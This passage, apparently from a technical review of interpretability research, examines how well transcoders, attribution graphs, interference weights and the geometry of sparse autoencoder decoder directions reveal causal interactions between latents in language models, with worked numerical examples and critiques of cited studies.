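Two networks can give the same output by different mechanisms, so high agreement between a replacement model and the original is weak evidence that a graph describes the original's mechanism. Agreement also varies a great deal with the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested transcoders for four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from an AI agent's memory tasks. The replacement for the smallest model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, almost twice the rate that Ameisen and colleagues found on varied text with the easy tokens removed.

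Interventions are more informative. Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in later latents. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph. They also made matching changes to activations in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting shifts pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but their normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful in this test.

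*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), a later paper by researchers who also have ties to Anthropic, compared the Jacobian of each transcoder with that of the MLP it imitates. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3, where 1 would mean that the transcoder and MLP respond in the same pattern. Almost all of the match came from latents that nearly copy single MLP neurons. The other latents together reached a similarity of only about 0.05.

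This matters mainly for paths of several steps. In the graph, the link from one latent's decoder to the next latent's encoder runs through the original model's connections. Between a latent's encoder and its decoder, however, the transcoder replaces the MLP. If the transcoder responds differently from the MLP, predictions get worse with each latent along the path. This fits the growing discrepancies that Ameisen and colleagues found.

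The Jacobian test is limited because it covers only very small changes, while interventions on latents are usually large, and because most of the transcoders tested were per-layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two open cross-layer transcoders and found that latents which relied more on their cross-layer connections resembled neurons less. They take this as a preliminary sign that those connections don't reflect the original computation.

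### What frozen attention hides

An attention head computes how strongly to attend to each earlier position, then copies information from those positions. Freezing the attention pattern keeps the copying in the graph but omits how the head computed where to attend.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the loss with this text: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" through a known mechanism, in which certain attention heads attend to a word that followed an earlier "Aunt". The graph contains edges from "Sally" latents on the earlier name to "say Sally" latents, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that name. In another example, the model chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to latents active after the letter B but didn't show how the model determined that B was correct. The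 researchers found three "correct answer" latents by hand, and interventions showed that these were crucial, but how attention uses them remained partly conjecture.

The missing step involves pairs of latents. A head computes an attention score by multiplying the activation at the current position (the query side) by a matrix W_QK and then by the activation at the earlier position (the key side). If both activations are sums of latents, the score is

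score = the sum over all pairs of aᵢ aⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ)

where i runs over the latents on the query side and j over those on the key side. This leaves out a constant scale, normalisation and the terms from offsets and errors. The head then compares scores across all earlier positions to decide how much to draw from each.

For example, suppose a latent for "the current word is Aunt" has strength 3 at the end of the text, and a latent for "the previous word was Aunt" has strength 2 on "Sally". If their pair weight, the part in brackets, is 2, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 to the score. Removing either latent or both lowers the score by 12. The two separate losses add up to 24, so the effect is non-additive. Better latents could not remove this effect, because the head multiplies the two sides. With a hundred active latents at each position, a single score has 10,000 such terms. Ameisen and colleagues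 proposed attributing attention to pairs in this way, but warned that there are many pairs and that several heads may share one function.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed weights between pairs of latents from the model and the SAE alone. For latents in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they calculated how strongly each latent, as a query, matches every other latent as a key in each head of the next attention layer. They then simulated how each query would divide its attention if every latent in the dictionary were available as a key. Some latents gave over 95% of their simulated attention to ten others in at least one head. Others were hubs that drew heavy attention from several queries.

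Removing one of these specialists from a real run changed attention in the expected head far more than removing a comparison latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder of similar length. The median ratio between the two changes was at least 43 for the specialised queries and at least 9 for the hubs. The latents identified from the weights therefore affect attention. But each experiment removed only one latent, so it did not test individual pairs. The simulated competition also differs from real text, in which only a few latents are active at each position.

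### Interference weights

A table of connections read from the weights, valid for every input, would be more useful than one graph per prompt. For two latents at the same position, the obvious entry is d · e, the dot product from the edge formula without the source's strength. Ameisen and colleagues call this the virtual weight, and it does not depend on the prompt. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that Dunefsky and colleagues found cases in GPT-2 where the tokens that activate a latent could be predicted from its weights alone.

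Because of superposition, most pairs of latents have a nonzero dot product whether or not the connection does anything useful. A latent for French and one for stylesheet links may have a large virtual weight between them but never be active on the same token. Researchers call such connections interference weights.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrate this in a small model trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so the table of connections would be the 100 × 100 identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But any table that passes through 20 dimensions has a rank of at most 20, and the identity has rank 100, so unwanted connections, called interference weights, are unavoidable. When the researchers trained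 the model twice from different random starts, the useful weights agreed between runs but the interference weights did not.

In a real model, it is hard to tell which virtual weights matter. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. A significant share of even the largest positive virtual weights joined latents that were never active together. The sample may have missed rare text on which those connections matter, but size alone is a poor guide to a connection's importance.

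Olah and colleagues discuss two principled definitions. The first is based on the difference between each weight and the ideal weight the model would have if it did not need to compress its features. The second is based on whether removing that weight alone makes the model's predictions worse. Both require too much computation for large dictionaries, because 10 million latents form about 100 trillion pairs.

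A correction that takes less computation uses co-activation. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight by the average product of the two latents' strengths, then divide by the target's average strength. Pairs that are never active together get zero, and far more of the remaining connections make sense. But the correction promotes some pairs with tiny virtual weights merely because the latents are often active together. It also misses inhibition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for well-known people suppress latents for "can't answer". If the suppression works perfectly, the two are never active together, so the correction removes the connection that keeps them apart. A graph for one prompt can miss inhibition too, since by default it shows only active latents.

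Virtual weights are easier to interpret within a restricted domain. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only latents active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most virtual weights between them became interpretable. For example, latents for "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9" promoted latents for sums ending in 5.

It is less clear whether researchers can ignore interference weights when they want a description that holds for all inputs. These connections exist in the model, and an unusual input could activate two latents that ordinary text never activates together. One hypothesis is that interference weights are a cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think interference probably matters much less for alignment than useful weights do, but they are not fully convinced, and they present the whole note with low confidence.

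### Reading a latent's role from the weights

Liu and Deng's work on attention is part of a broader account of latents that starts from weights instead of example texts. It compares each latent with four parts of the model:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Encoder with input-token vectors | Which tokens tend to activate the latent |
| Decoder with output-token vectors | Which next tokens the latent promotes |
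| Decoder with the next layer's query matrices | What the latent's position looks for |
| Decoder with the next layer's key matrices | How strongly the position attracts attention |

The first two comparisons identify latents clearly linked to particular tokens. Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. By their output measure, about a quarter of latents in the two Gemma models qualified on average, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama, which uses separate vectors for input and output tokens, latents tied to input tokens were common in early layers, and latents tied to output tokens were common in late ones. These proportions depend on cut-offs set at the median of one chosen layer, so they don't measure how many latents have a meaning. When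 Liu and Deng moved the cut-offs, the pattern across layers changed little for the output measure and somewhat more for the input measure.

In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparison latent did. Many non-semantic latents had strong roles in attention instead. Semantic latents generally took less part in attention than other latents in the Gemma models, but sometimes took more in Llama's early layers.

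A latent without a clear set of tokens may therefore still direct attention in a specific way, which a label based on example texts would miss. However, the evidence for this is narrower than the four comparisons suggest. The interventions used the prompt on which each latent was most active, so they don't establish what it does at ordinary activation strengths, and they tracked attention only into the next layer.

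## What the angle between two features says about their interaction

If the angle between two decoder directions showed whether the latents interact, researchers could list every interaction in a dictionary from its weights alone. The idea is reasonable because, in the classic account of superposition, features with overlapping directions interfere with one another.

### Overlap as a cost

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial features. Each input is a list of features, most of them 0 and the rest random numbers between 0 and 1. The network has a direction wᵢ for each feature i, in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. It adds up the directions of the features that are present, scaled by their values, and then recovers each value from the sum:

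recovered fᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum over all other features is the interference, to which each feature contributes in proportion to its overlap with feature i. A negative offset bᵢ can cancel small amounts of interference.

Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss. With the ReLU it can, because the ReLU sets negative interference to zero. Suppose two features share a single dimension, with directions 1 and −1. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the network recovers 1 for the first feature and ReLU(−1) = 0 for the second. Both values are correct. If both features are present at full strength, they cancel and the network recovers neither. But if each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, they occur together on only one input in 400.

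When features were equally rare, equally important and unrelated, training spread their directions out, much as electric charges spread over a sphere. The directions formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this regularity was specific to their toy model.

An overlap that is larger in magnitude can disturb a feature less than a smaller one. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others have a cosine of −0.81. When only one of the two features is present, the ReLU removes the negative overlap, but the positive overlap interferes unless the offset cancels it.

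The angle also depends on how often features occur together. When features tended to occur together, training made them perpendicular if there was room. With less room, it placed them close together, and with even less, it merged them into one direction. Mutually exclusive features tended to end up with opposing directions. A right angle could therefore mean that two features were unrelated, or that they occurred together so often that training had separated them.

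### Right angles by chance

In hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular, so a right angle between them is less notable than it would be in two dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The residual stream of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, has 768 dimensions, so the standard deviation there is 0.036, and about 95% of random pairs are within roughly 4 degrees of perpendicular.

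*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises this problem for two earlier findings, that hierarchically related concepts have perpendicular representations and that the members of a category form a polytope (a many-dimensional version of a polygon). It argues that both results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" and can appear even where they should not. The paper studies concepts that researchers define in advance rather than SAE latents, but the same objection applies to near-perpendicular latents.

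A large dictionary also makes it harder to infer a relationship from a clear overlap. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, there are about 134 million pairs, and the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.2 by chance. A typical direction's nearest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.14. That would be almost four standard deviations from zero for a pair chosen in advance, but it isn't evidence of a relationship between a feature and its closest match in a dictionary this large.

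On average, random directions are also almost as close to perpendicular as possible. The root-mean-square cosine among 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions is at least 0.035, and for random directions it is 0.036. Training can barely reduce this average overlap, so it can only change which pairs overlap.

These figures assume that directions are equally likely to point anywhere, but in trained dictionaries they aren't. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025) examined decoder directions from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and found that they vary far more along some dimensions than others. If directions lie mostly within the same hundred dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation closer to 0.1, so a fair baseline needs the same uneven spread as the real dictionary.

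### Overlap that helps

The 2022 account treats interference as something for the network to avoid or filter out. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that interference can also help. The researchers used the same kind of network but replaced the artificial features with words from Wikipedia. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The true features are therefore known, and they have the correlations found in real text.

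The simplest case is two words that always appear together and are stored in one dimension. If both have the direction √½, about 0.71, their dot product is ½. When both words are present, the network recovers each one as ½ from its own signal plus ½ from the other, for a total of 1. Their cosine is 1, the greatest overlap possible, and this overlap supplies half of each word's recovered value. The arrangement fails only when one word appears alone, because the network then recovers ½ for both words.

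This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the two directions add up to 1, compared with 2 when the words are stored separately at full length. In general, a network that filters out interference needs a direction of about length one for every feature it represents. A network that uses the correlations can instead project the data onto its m main directions of variation, where m is the number of dimensions, and the squared weights then add up to m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, therefore favours the arrangement in which overlap helps. This works well only if a few directions capture most of the variation in the data, as they do in much real text. In the earlier toy experiments, features in a correlated set were present together but had independent values, so they had less variation in common.

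The researchers first tested this on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle that matched the correlations. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs. With 12, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. The correlations were the same throughout, so the angles reflected the number of dimensions as well as the relationship between features.

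On the Wikipedia data, words clustered by topic when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay.

The network barely recovered "Beatles" when given that word alone, but it did much better in real passages, with an R² above 0.5, where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Overlap with the other words improved recovery in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without it, the ReLU and a negative offset mostly filtered out the false positive.

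Words varied in how much they relied on either one. In a network with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words, with a cut-off R² of 0.5. Another 4,073 words needed the ReLU.

These results come from networks that only compress and restore their input, using the same weights for both steps. The researchers also found topic clusters in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far, but that task also rewards storing the input. A language model must predict the next token, which may favour other arrangements of features.

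Two further results limit what anyone can infer from a sensible-looking arrangement of features. Words that the network recovered poorly, with an R² below 0.3, still sat in the right topic clusters. Their position reflected which words they appear with in text, not how accurately the network represented them. Directions can also form a meaningful pattern when features never occur together more than chance would predict. The researchers trained a network to predict where one American city lies relative to another, showing it each pair only once. A linear probe fitted on some cities' vectors could then predict the coordinates of other cities from theirs, with an R² of 0.98. This geometry came from a quantity the network used in its computation, not from co-occurrence.

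### Clusters in a trained dictionary

If co-occurrence shapes geometry in language models too, latents that are active in the same texts should have similar decoder directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* tested this on a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 16,000 latents. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two latents as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same 256-token block. They grouped the latents once by co-occurrence and once by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.

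The two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did after the researchers shuffled the labels. In a second test, a simple classifier predicted a latent's co-occurrence group from its decoder direction, and it beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. Latents for mathematics and code, for instance, formed a distinct region.

This is good evidence that geometry tracks co-occurrence at a coarse scale. The standard deviations show how confidently we can rule out chance, not how strong the association is, and with thousands of latents even a weak association would give a large number. The result also concerns large groups, so it is weak evidence about any one pair. An overlap interaction requires both latents to be active on the same token, which may never happen even if they are active in the same block of 256 tokens.

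A raw cosine combines everything two directions have in common, so similarity can also come from properties unrelated to the concepts under study. The same researchers looked for parallelograms in the model's early activations, such as one in which the step from Austria to Vienna equals the step from Switzerland to Bern. At first they found mostly noise, much of it from word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names, which distorted the parallelogram. Projecting out irrelevant directions such as word length made the parallelograms much clearer.

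### Effective interference

The measure of interference in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, which takes co-activation into account, follows from the squared length of a reconstruction. Leaving the constant offset aside, this is

‖x̂‖² = Σᵢ fᵢ² + 2 Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ) fᵢ fⱼ

where the second sum counts each pair once. The strengths change from token to token but the directions do not. Averaged over the data, the cross-term for one pair, without the factor of 2, is therefore

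Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × average of fᵢfⱼ

The product fᵢfⱼ is zero on every token where either latent is inactive. Its average is thus the share of tokens on which both are active, times the average product on those tokens. This gives the paper's formula for effective interference,

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

in which ρ is the cosine, π the frequency of co-activation and M the average product of the strengths when both latents are active. Three invented pairs show how the factors trade off:

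| Cosine (ρ) | Co-activation frequency (π) | Average product (M) | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.02 |

The first pair has by far the largest overlap but no interference. Absorption creates pairs like this. The decoder directions for "starts with S" and "short", p and (p + c)/√2, have a cosine of 0.71, but the two latents are never active together.

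The other two pairs have the same average cross-term, but it is spread differently across tokens. In one pair, the features are active together on one token in ten, with a cross-term of 0.2 each time. In the other, they are active together on one token in a thousand, with a cross-term of 20. A few hundred tokens of text would almost certainly reveal the first interaction and probably miss the second, so the researchers report the three factors as well as their product.

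Positive interference is called "constructive" because it makes the reconstruction longer than expected from the separate contributions, and negative interference is called "destructive" because it makes the reconstruction shorter. Both terms describe the reconstruction's length, not its accuracy. In the word networks, by contrast, the helpful overlap improved the recovery of a feature.

### How SAEs handle overlap

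The researchers trained several kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 latents and about 40 active per token, on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M. In the most constrained version, each latent used the same direction for its encoder and decoder, with no encoder offset. During training, squared overlap across the whole dictionary rose, while squared effective interference fell from its peak.

The rise alone is unsurprising, because the decoder directions started out random, and random directions have almost the lowest average overlap possible. The fall is more informative, because it means training reduced the overlaps that mattered for the reconstruction and left others alone.

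If French has direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and recipe has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5, they add up to the activation (5, 4). An encoder that uses the same directions computes strengths of 5 for French and 6.2 for recipe, because each result includes part of the other latent's contribution. The reconstruction is then about (8.7, 5.0), which is much longer than the original activation. Perpendicular directions would remove this double counting, so training pushes apart the directions of latents that are active together. Latents that are never active together do not cause this error. The paper proves the effect for one small training step with two active latents, and the experiments suggest that the tendency persists with 40.

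Another solution is to give each latent an encoder direction separate from its decoder direction, as most SAEs do. If French has the encoder direction (1, −0.75) and recipe has (0, 1.25), the readings for (5, 4) are 2 and 5, both correct, although the decoder directions still have a cosine of 0.6. Similarly, when the trained SAEs' encoders were free to differ from their decoders, pairs of latents that were often and strongly active together tended to have positive decoder cosines, but one latent's encoder barely responded to the other's decoder direction. Two latents can therefore have overlapping decoder directions without distorting each other's readings.

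The overlap is also large enough to matter. In SAEs with separate encoders, the absolute values of the cross-terms summed to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. Their net sum was 15–25%, because positive and negative terms partly cancelled. Public SAEs that another group trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B generally showed even more interference.

Even when a reconstruction is a plain sum of contributions, much of its length can come from their overlap. According to the paper, however, effective interference does not establish causal relevance or an effect on behaviour. Apart from normalisation, later layers read specific directions, so a tiny cross-term along a direction that decides the next token can matter more than a large one along directions that no later component reads. The measure is also specific to one SAE, since another could divide the same activation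 into latents with different cross-terms.

### From direction to effect

Connecting angles to effects means including what the rest of the model does. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, set out to match latents between SAEs, and for this they compared three kinds of similarity:

- Decoder similarity is the cosine between two decoder directions.
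- Activation similarity is the average of fⱼfₖ divided by √(average fⱼ² × average fₖ²). It is 0 if the latents are never active together and 1 if their strengths are always in the same proportion.
- Causal similarity compares the changes in the output when an experimenter removes each latent separately. It is the average dot product of the two changes, scaled in the same way.

Their first proposition is that decoder and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Either can be 1 while the other is 0. For example, an SAE might split French into one latent for news and another for fiction, which would have the same decoder direction but never be active together. Conversely, two latents with perpendicular decoder directions could always be active together at equal strength.

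The second proposition brings in the output. Suppose the rest of the model is a fixed linear map J. Removing latent j then changes the output by −fⱼJdⱼ, and removing latent k changes it by −fₖJdₖ. The dot product of these changes is fⱼfₖ(Jdⱼ · Jdₖ). The strengths vary between tokens and the second factor is constant, so averaging and scaling give

causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine between Jdⱼ and Jdₖ

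The causal similarity of two latents depends on the cosine between their decoder directions after the map, not before it, and the two cosines can be completely different. For example, let J be (1 1), a map that adds two numbers. It sends the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both to 1, so they change the output in the same direction. If the latents are always active in the same proportion, their causal similarity is 1 even though their decoder cosine is 0. A map can also make overlapping directions perpendicular, as the map with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) does to the French and recipe directions, whose cosine is 0.6.

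Causal similarity in this setting can't exceed activation similarity in size, because a cosine can't exceed 1. The two halves of the split French latent have the same effect when active, but they would score 0 because the measure compares effects on the same tokens.

In a transformer, J changes with the input, so Suvorikova and colleagues replace activation similarity with a version that weights each token by how strongly the output responds to the two directions at that token. The resulting bound still applies to a linear approximation of the effects, which is reliable only when removing a latent makes a small change to the activation, and many experiments make larger changes.

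Causal similarity is also easy to mistake for interaction, but it only measures whether two latents push the output in the same way. It doesn't measure whether one latent changes the other, or whether their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Under a fixed linear map, effects always add, so two latents can have a causal similarity of 1 without any non-additive effect.

### Interaction between perpendicular features

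Perpendicular latents can have a non-additive effect, as French and question did on the neuron that passed on only what exceeded 6. Comparing two neurons makes clear why neither angles nor co-activation can reveal such an effect. Let a and b be two features with perpendicular directions, each either 0 or 1. Two neurons in the next layer both read the sum a + b, but the second has an offset of −1:

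| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first neuron adds the features. When both are present, removing either lowers its output by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2. The second neuron computes a logical AND, because it is active only when both features are present. Removing either feature or both lowers its output by 1, so the effects don't add.

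The two neurons differ only in their offset. In both cases, the features have a cosine of 0 and are active together equally often, so their effective interference is 0. Their connections to the two neurons also have equal weights. When both features are present, the neurons respond identically to a small change, since each neuron's output changes one for one with a or b. Therefore, no formula that uses only decoder directions and activation statistics can distinguish features that add from features that interact.

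When a neuron has a threshold, the effect of overlap can also depend on which other features are present. Suppose a third feature's direction is not quite perpendicular to the other two, so that it adds 0.3 to the neurons' summed input. With a and the third feature present but b absent, the AND neuron outputs 0.3 when it should output 0. With the third feature alone, it still outputs 0 because the offset absorbs the overlap. Whether the same angle causes an error therefore depends on how close the neuron already is to its threshold.

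## Tests of whether geometry finds causal links

Angles between decoder directions can mislead, but they can still be useful in practice if most latents that affect one another have similar directions. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) relies on this similarity. It compares SAE decoder directions across layers and joins similar latents into "flow graphs". It then uses the graphs to steer a model at several layers at once, amplifying or suppressing latents to change the model's output. Droste and colleagues tested how many causal links such a search would find.

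### Triples of latents

The study used three latents at a time in Pythia-160M: a state latent in the residual stream after layer 7, an update latent in the output of layer 8's MLP, and a target latent in the residual stream after layer 8. For example, a state latent for French and an update latent for cooking might together activate a target latent for French recipes.

The researchers trained a TopK SAE for each of the three places, with 33,024 latents and 100 active per token. That makes about 36 trillion possible triples, far too many to test. They ran the model on 20 million tokens and, on each token, kept the triples in which the state and update latents were strongly active and the MLP changed the target a lot. They measured that change by encoding the residual stream with and without the MLP's output. They then cut the resulting 199 million candidates to a "transition atlas" of 262,735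 triples by dropping those with too little data and pruning further.

They ranked the triples by an interaction score:

score = (E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / standard deviation of t

Here E[t | s, u] is the target's average strength on tokens where the state and update latents are both active, E[t | s] is its average where the state latent is active, and so on. Suppose the target averages 0.2 overall, 1 when the state latent is active, 1 when the update latent is active, and 5 when both are. The numerator is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 3.2, and with a standard deviation of 1.6 the score is 2. If the target averaged only 1.8 when both were active, that would be the overall average plus the two separate increases of 0.8, and the score would be 0.

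This score comes from ordinary text, so it is a correlation. To test for causation, the researchers ablated the update latent on tokens where the state and update latents were both active. A triple passed if the target's average strength rose or fell by at least two of its own standard deviations. In the example, a fall from 5 to 1 would be 2.5 standard deviations.

### High precision, low recall

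In Pythia-160M, 38,125 triples (14.5% of the atlas) passed. In 88.0% of these, the target's decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with both the state latent's and the update latent's. In 62.1%, both cosines were below 0.4. A cosine of 0.4 is far above chance in 768 dimensions, so these links would be hard to find by lowering the cut-off slightly.

The figures for the update latent alone show the precision and recall that a search by cosine would have. Precision is the share of selected triples that passed, and recall is the share of passing triples that the search selected.

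| Minimum update–target cosine | Triples selected | Triples that passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |

Strong effects are almost five times as common among triples with a cosine of at least 0.7 as in the atlas overall. Droste and colleagues suggest that in these cases the update latent writes the target feature directly. But the search finds only about 6% of passing triples, and including triples with a high state–target cosine raises this only to 12%.

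Recall here is measured against the atlas, which omits links that pruning removed. The counts are of triples, so the same link between an update latent and a target can appear many times with different state latents. A few strong low-cosine links could therefore account for many of the 38,125 triples. The paper doesn't report how many distinct update-target pairs there are.

Geometry did better in Gemma-3-4B. For the step from layer 21 to layer 22, the researchers used public SAEs and tested only the 30,000 triples with the highest interaction scores. Of these, 12,139 passed. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the passing triples and below 0.4 in 18.9%. Picking 30,000 triples by update–target cosine instead would have included 68.2% of the passing triples, while picking by state–target cosine would have included 13.8%.

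In both models, cosine misses a large share of the strong effects that the researchers tested. The two results are not directly comparable, because one comes from a whole atlas and the other from the top-ranked part of one, and the SAEs differ. The researchers also tested only one step between layers in each model, so it is too early to say that cosine misses about nine in ten causal links in language models generally.

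### What the ablations leave open

Droste and colleagues describe most strong transitions as interactions that depend on the state latent. Their main ablations don't establish this, because they remove only the update latent, and only where the state latent is active. Testing whether the target depends on both would also require removing the state latent, or comparing the update latent's effect with and without the state latent.

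A smaller experiment removed state latents but measured the effect on the update latent. Among the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% passed the threshold, and the median effect was 40.6 standard deviations. State latents often have a large effect on what the MLP writes. However, this is consistent with a simple chain in which the state latent activates the update latent, which activates the target, and every step could be additive.

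The evidence that the two latents act jointly on the target therefore comes mostly from the interaction score. The score could also be high if the two latents are active together in a kind of text where something else activates the target. For instance, the target might respond to the ingredient lists in French recipes.

### The angle that matters in this experiment

The ablation's effect follows the edge formula of attribution graphs. Before the TopK selection, removing an update latent with strength f and decoder direction d lowers the target's reading by f × (d · e), where e is the target's encoder direction. The decoder cosine uses the target's decoder direction instead of e, so it is a good substitute for d · e, apart from a scale factor, only if the two directions are similar. SAE training often makes them differ.

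Absorption, for example, can leave a "starts with S" latent with decoder direction p and encoder direction p − c, where c represents the word "short". An update latent that writes c has a decoder cosine of 0 with the "starts with S" latent, but each unit of c lowers that latent's reading by 1. A search by decoder cosine would miss this link. Such a search can also suggest a link that doesn't exist. The decoder directions of the French and recipe latents have a cosine of 0.6, but if the French latent's encoder direction is (1, −0.75), the recipe latent has no effect on its reading.

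The effect also depends on the update latent's strength, and the TopK selection adds a threshold. A target that barely ranks among the 100 strongest latents can drop to zero if its activation falls slightly. One way the state latent could matter is by lifting the target over this threshold.

Comparing the update latent's decoder with the target's encoder might therefore easily reveal some of the links that decoder cosine missed. Droste and colleagues did not include that comparison, so their result is evidence against decoder cosine, not against geometric measures in general.

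*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends decoder cosine for a different purpose, finding redundant latents. It argues that encoder directions are unsuitable for this because they lie roughly perpendicular to typical activations, which keeps most latents inactive. Decoder cosine is a sensible choice for finding redundancy because two latents with the same decoder direction write the same thing, but this doesn't imply that either one activates the other.

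### Latents that match a feature but never activate

A latent can have almost exactly the right decoder direction for a feature and still not respond to it. Bal (2026) showed this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into eight dimensions. The network dropped the ten least important features and kept the other 22. Bal trained an SAE with 128 latents, four of them active at a time, and counted a feature as recovered if at least one decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

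The SAE recovered all 22 features by this standard. But for two of them, the matching latent was inactive on all 500 inputs that contained only that feature, so removing the latent changed nothing. Bal calls such a match causally inert. The cosines of these two matches were 0.9997 and 0.9998. In a worse SAE, with 13 active latents, three of 18 recovered features had inert matches.

Every inert match in these two SAEs came from the opposite pairs that superposition produces. The network had stored two features in opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE had learned one latent for that axis. The SAE's encoder passes only positive readings, so the latent was active for one feature and not the other.

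The audit is less damaging to geometry than it may appear. A measure that kept the sign would have given these matches cosines near −1 and rejected them. Among latents that were active, higher cosines went with more specific effects: the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.86 in the better SAE and 0.47 in the worse one. (Bal's abstract gives an inert rate of up to 77%, but this comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 best matches in the worse SAE. Only one of the 17 inert ones reached a cosine of 0.90.)

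The inert latents were also useful for precise steering, although someone monitoring them would never detect the intended feature. When Bal pushed along their decoder directions with a negative sign, that feature's output rose 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average.

Bal used example prompts to estimate directions for 83 concepts in GPT-2 small. Only seven of these directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with a latent, and one of those seven latents was inert. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often such latents are inert in real models.

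### Causal latents and matched controls

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, looked for another geometric difference between the latents that most affect the model's output and other latents, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used gradients to estimate each latent's effect on the output and called the top 2% causal (328 of 16,384 latents in the smallest SAE). They compared these with control latents of matching magnitude. The average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of all other latents was practically the same in both groups, including in SAEs with up to a million latents.

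How crowded or isolated a latent's direction is doesn't show whether the latent influences the output. But this result is only weak evidence about links between latents. It concerns causal effects on the final output rather than on other latents, and an average over thousands of cosines, most of them close to zero, would hide the few large overlaps that might matter.

Their other experiments suggest that activity matters a lot. When they replaced the encoder with random directions, nearly every latent became active, and the number that passed the threshold for causal influence rose from 328 to 3,040. When they kept the encoder and shuffled the decoder directions among latents, 170 still passed.

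Sarkar and Deka also report a toy test in which SAEs recovered none of 50 known causal directions in 64 dimensions, even at a cosine cut-off of 0.3. This result is hard to interpret because ten random directions would meet that cut-off for about four of the 50 by chance, so the zero may reflect a problem with the test.

### Where overlap does predict influence

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found that decoder overlap predicts effects on a model's output. In Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, they chose pairs of latents from the same layer with unrelated descriptions but overlapping decoder directions. Steering along one latent's direction shifted the model's predictions towards tokens associated with the other. The shift was larger for pairs with more overlap, even after the researchers controlled for how similar the descriptions were.

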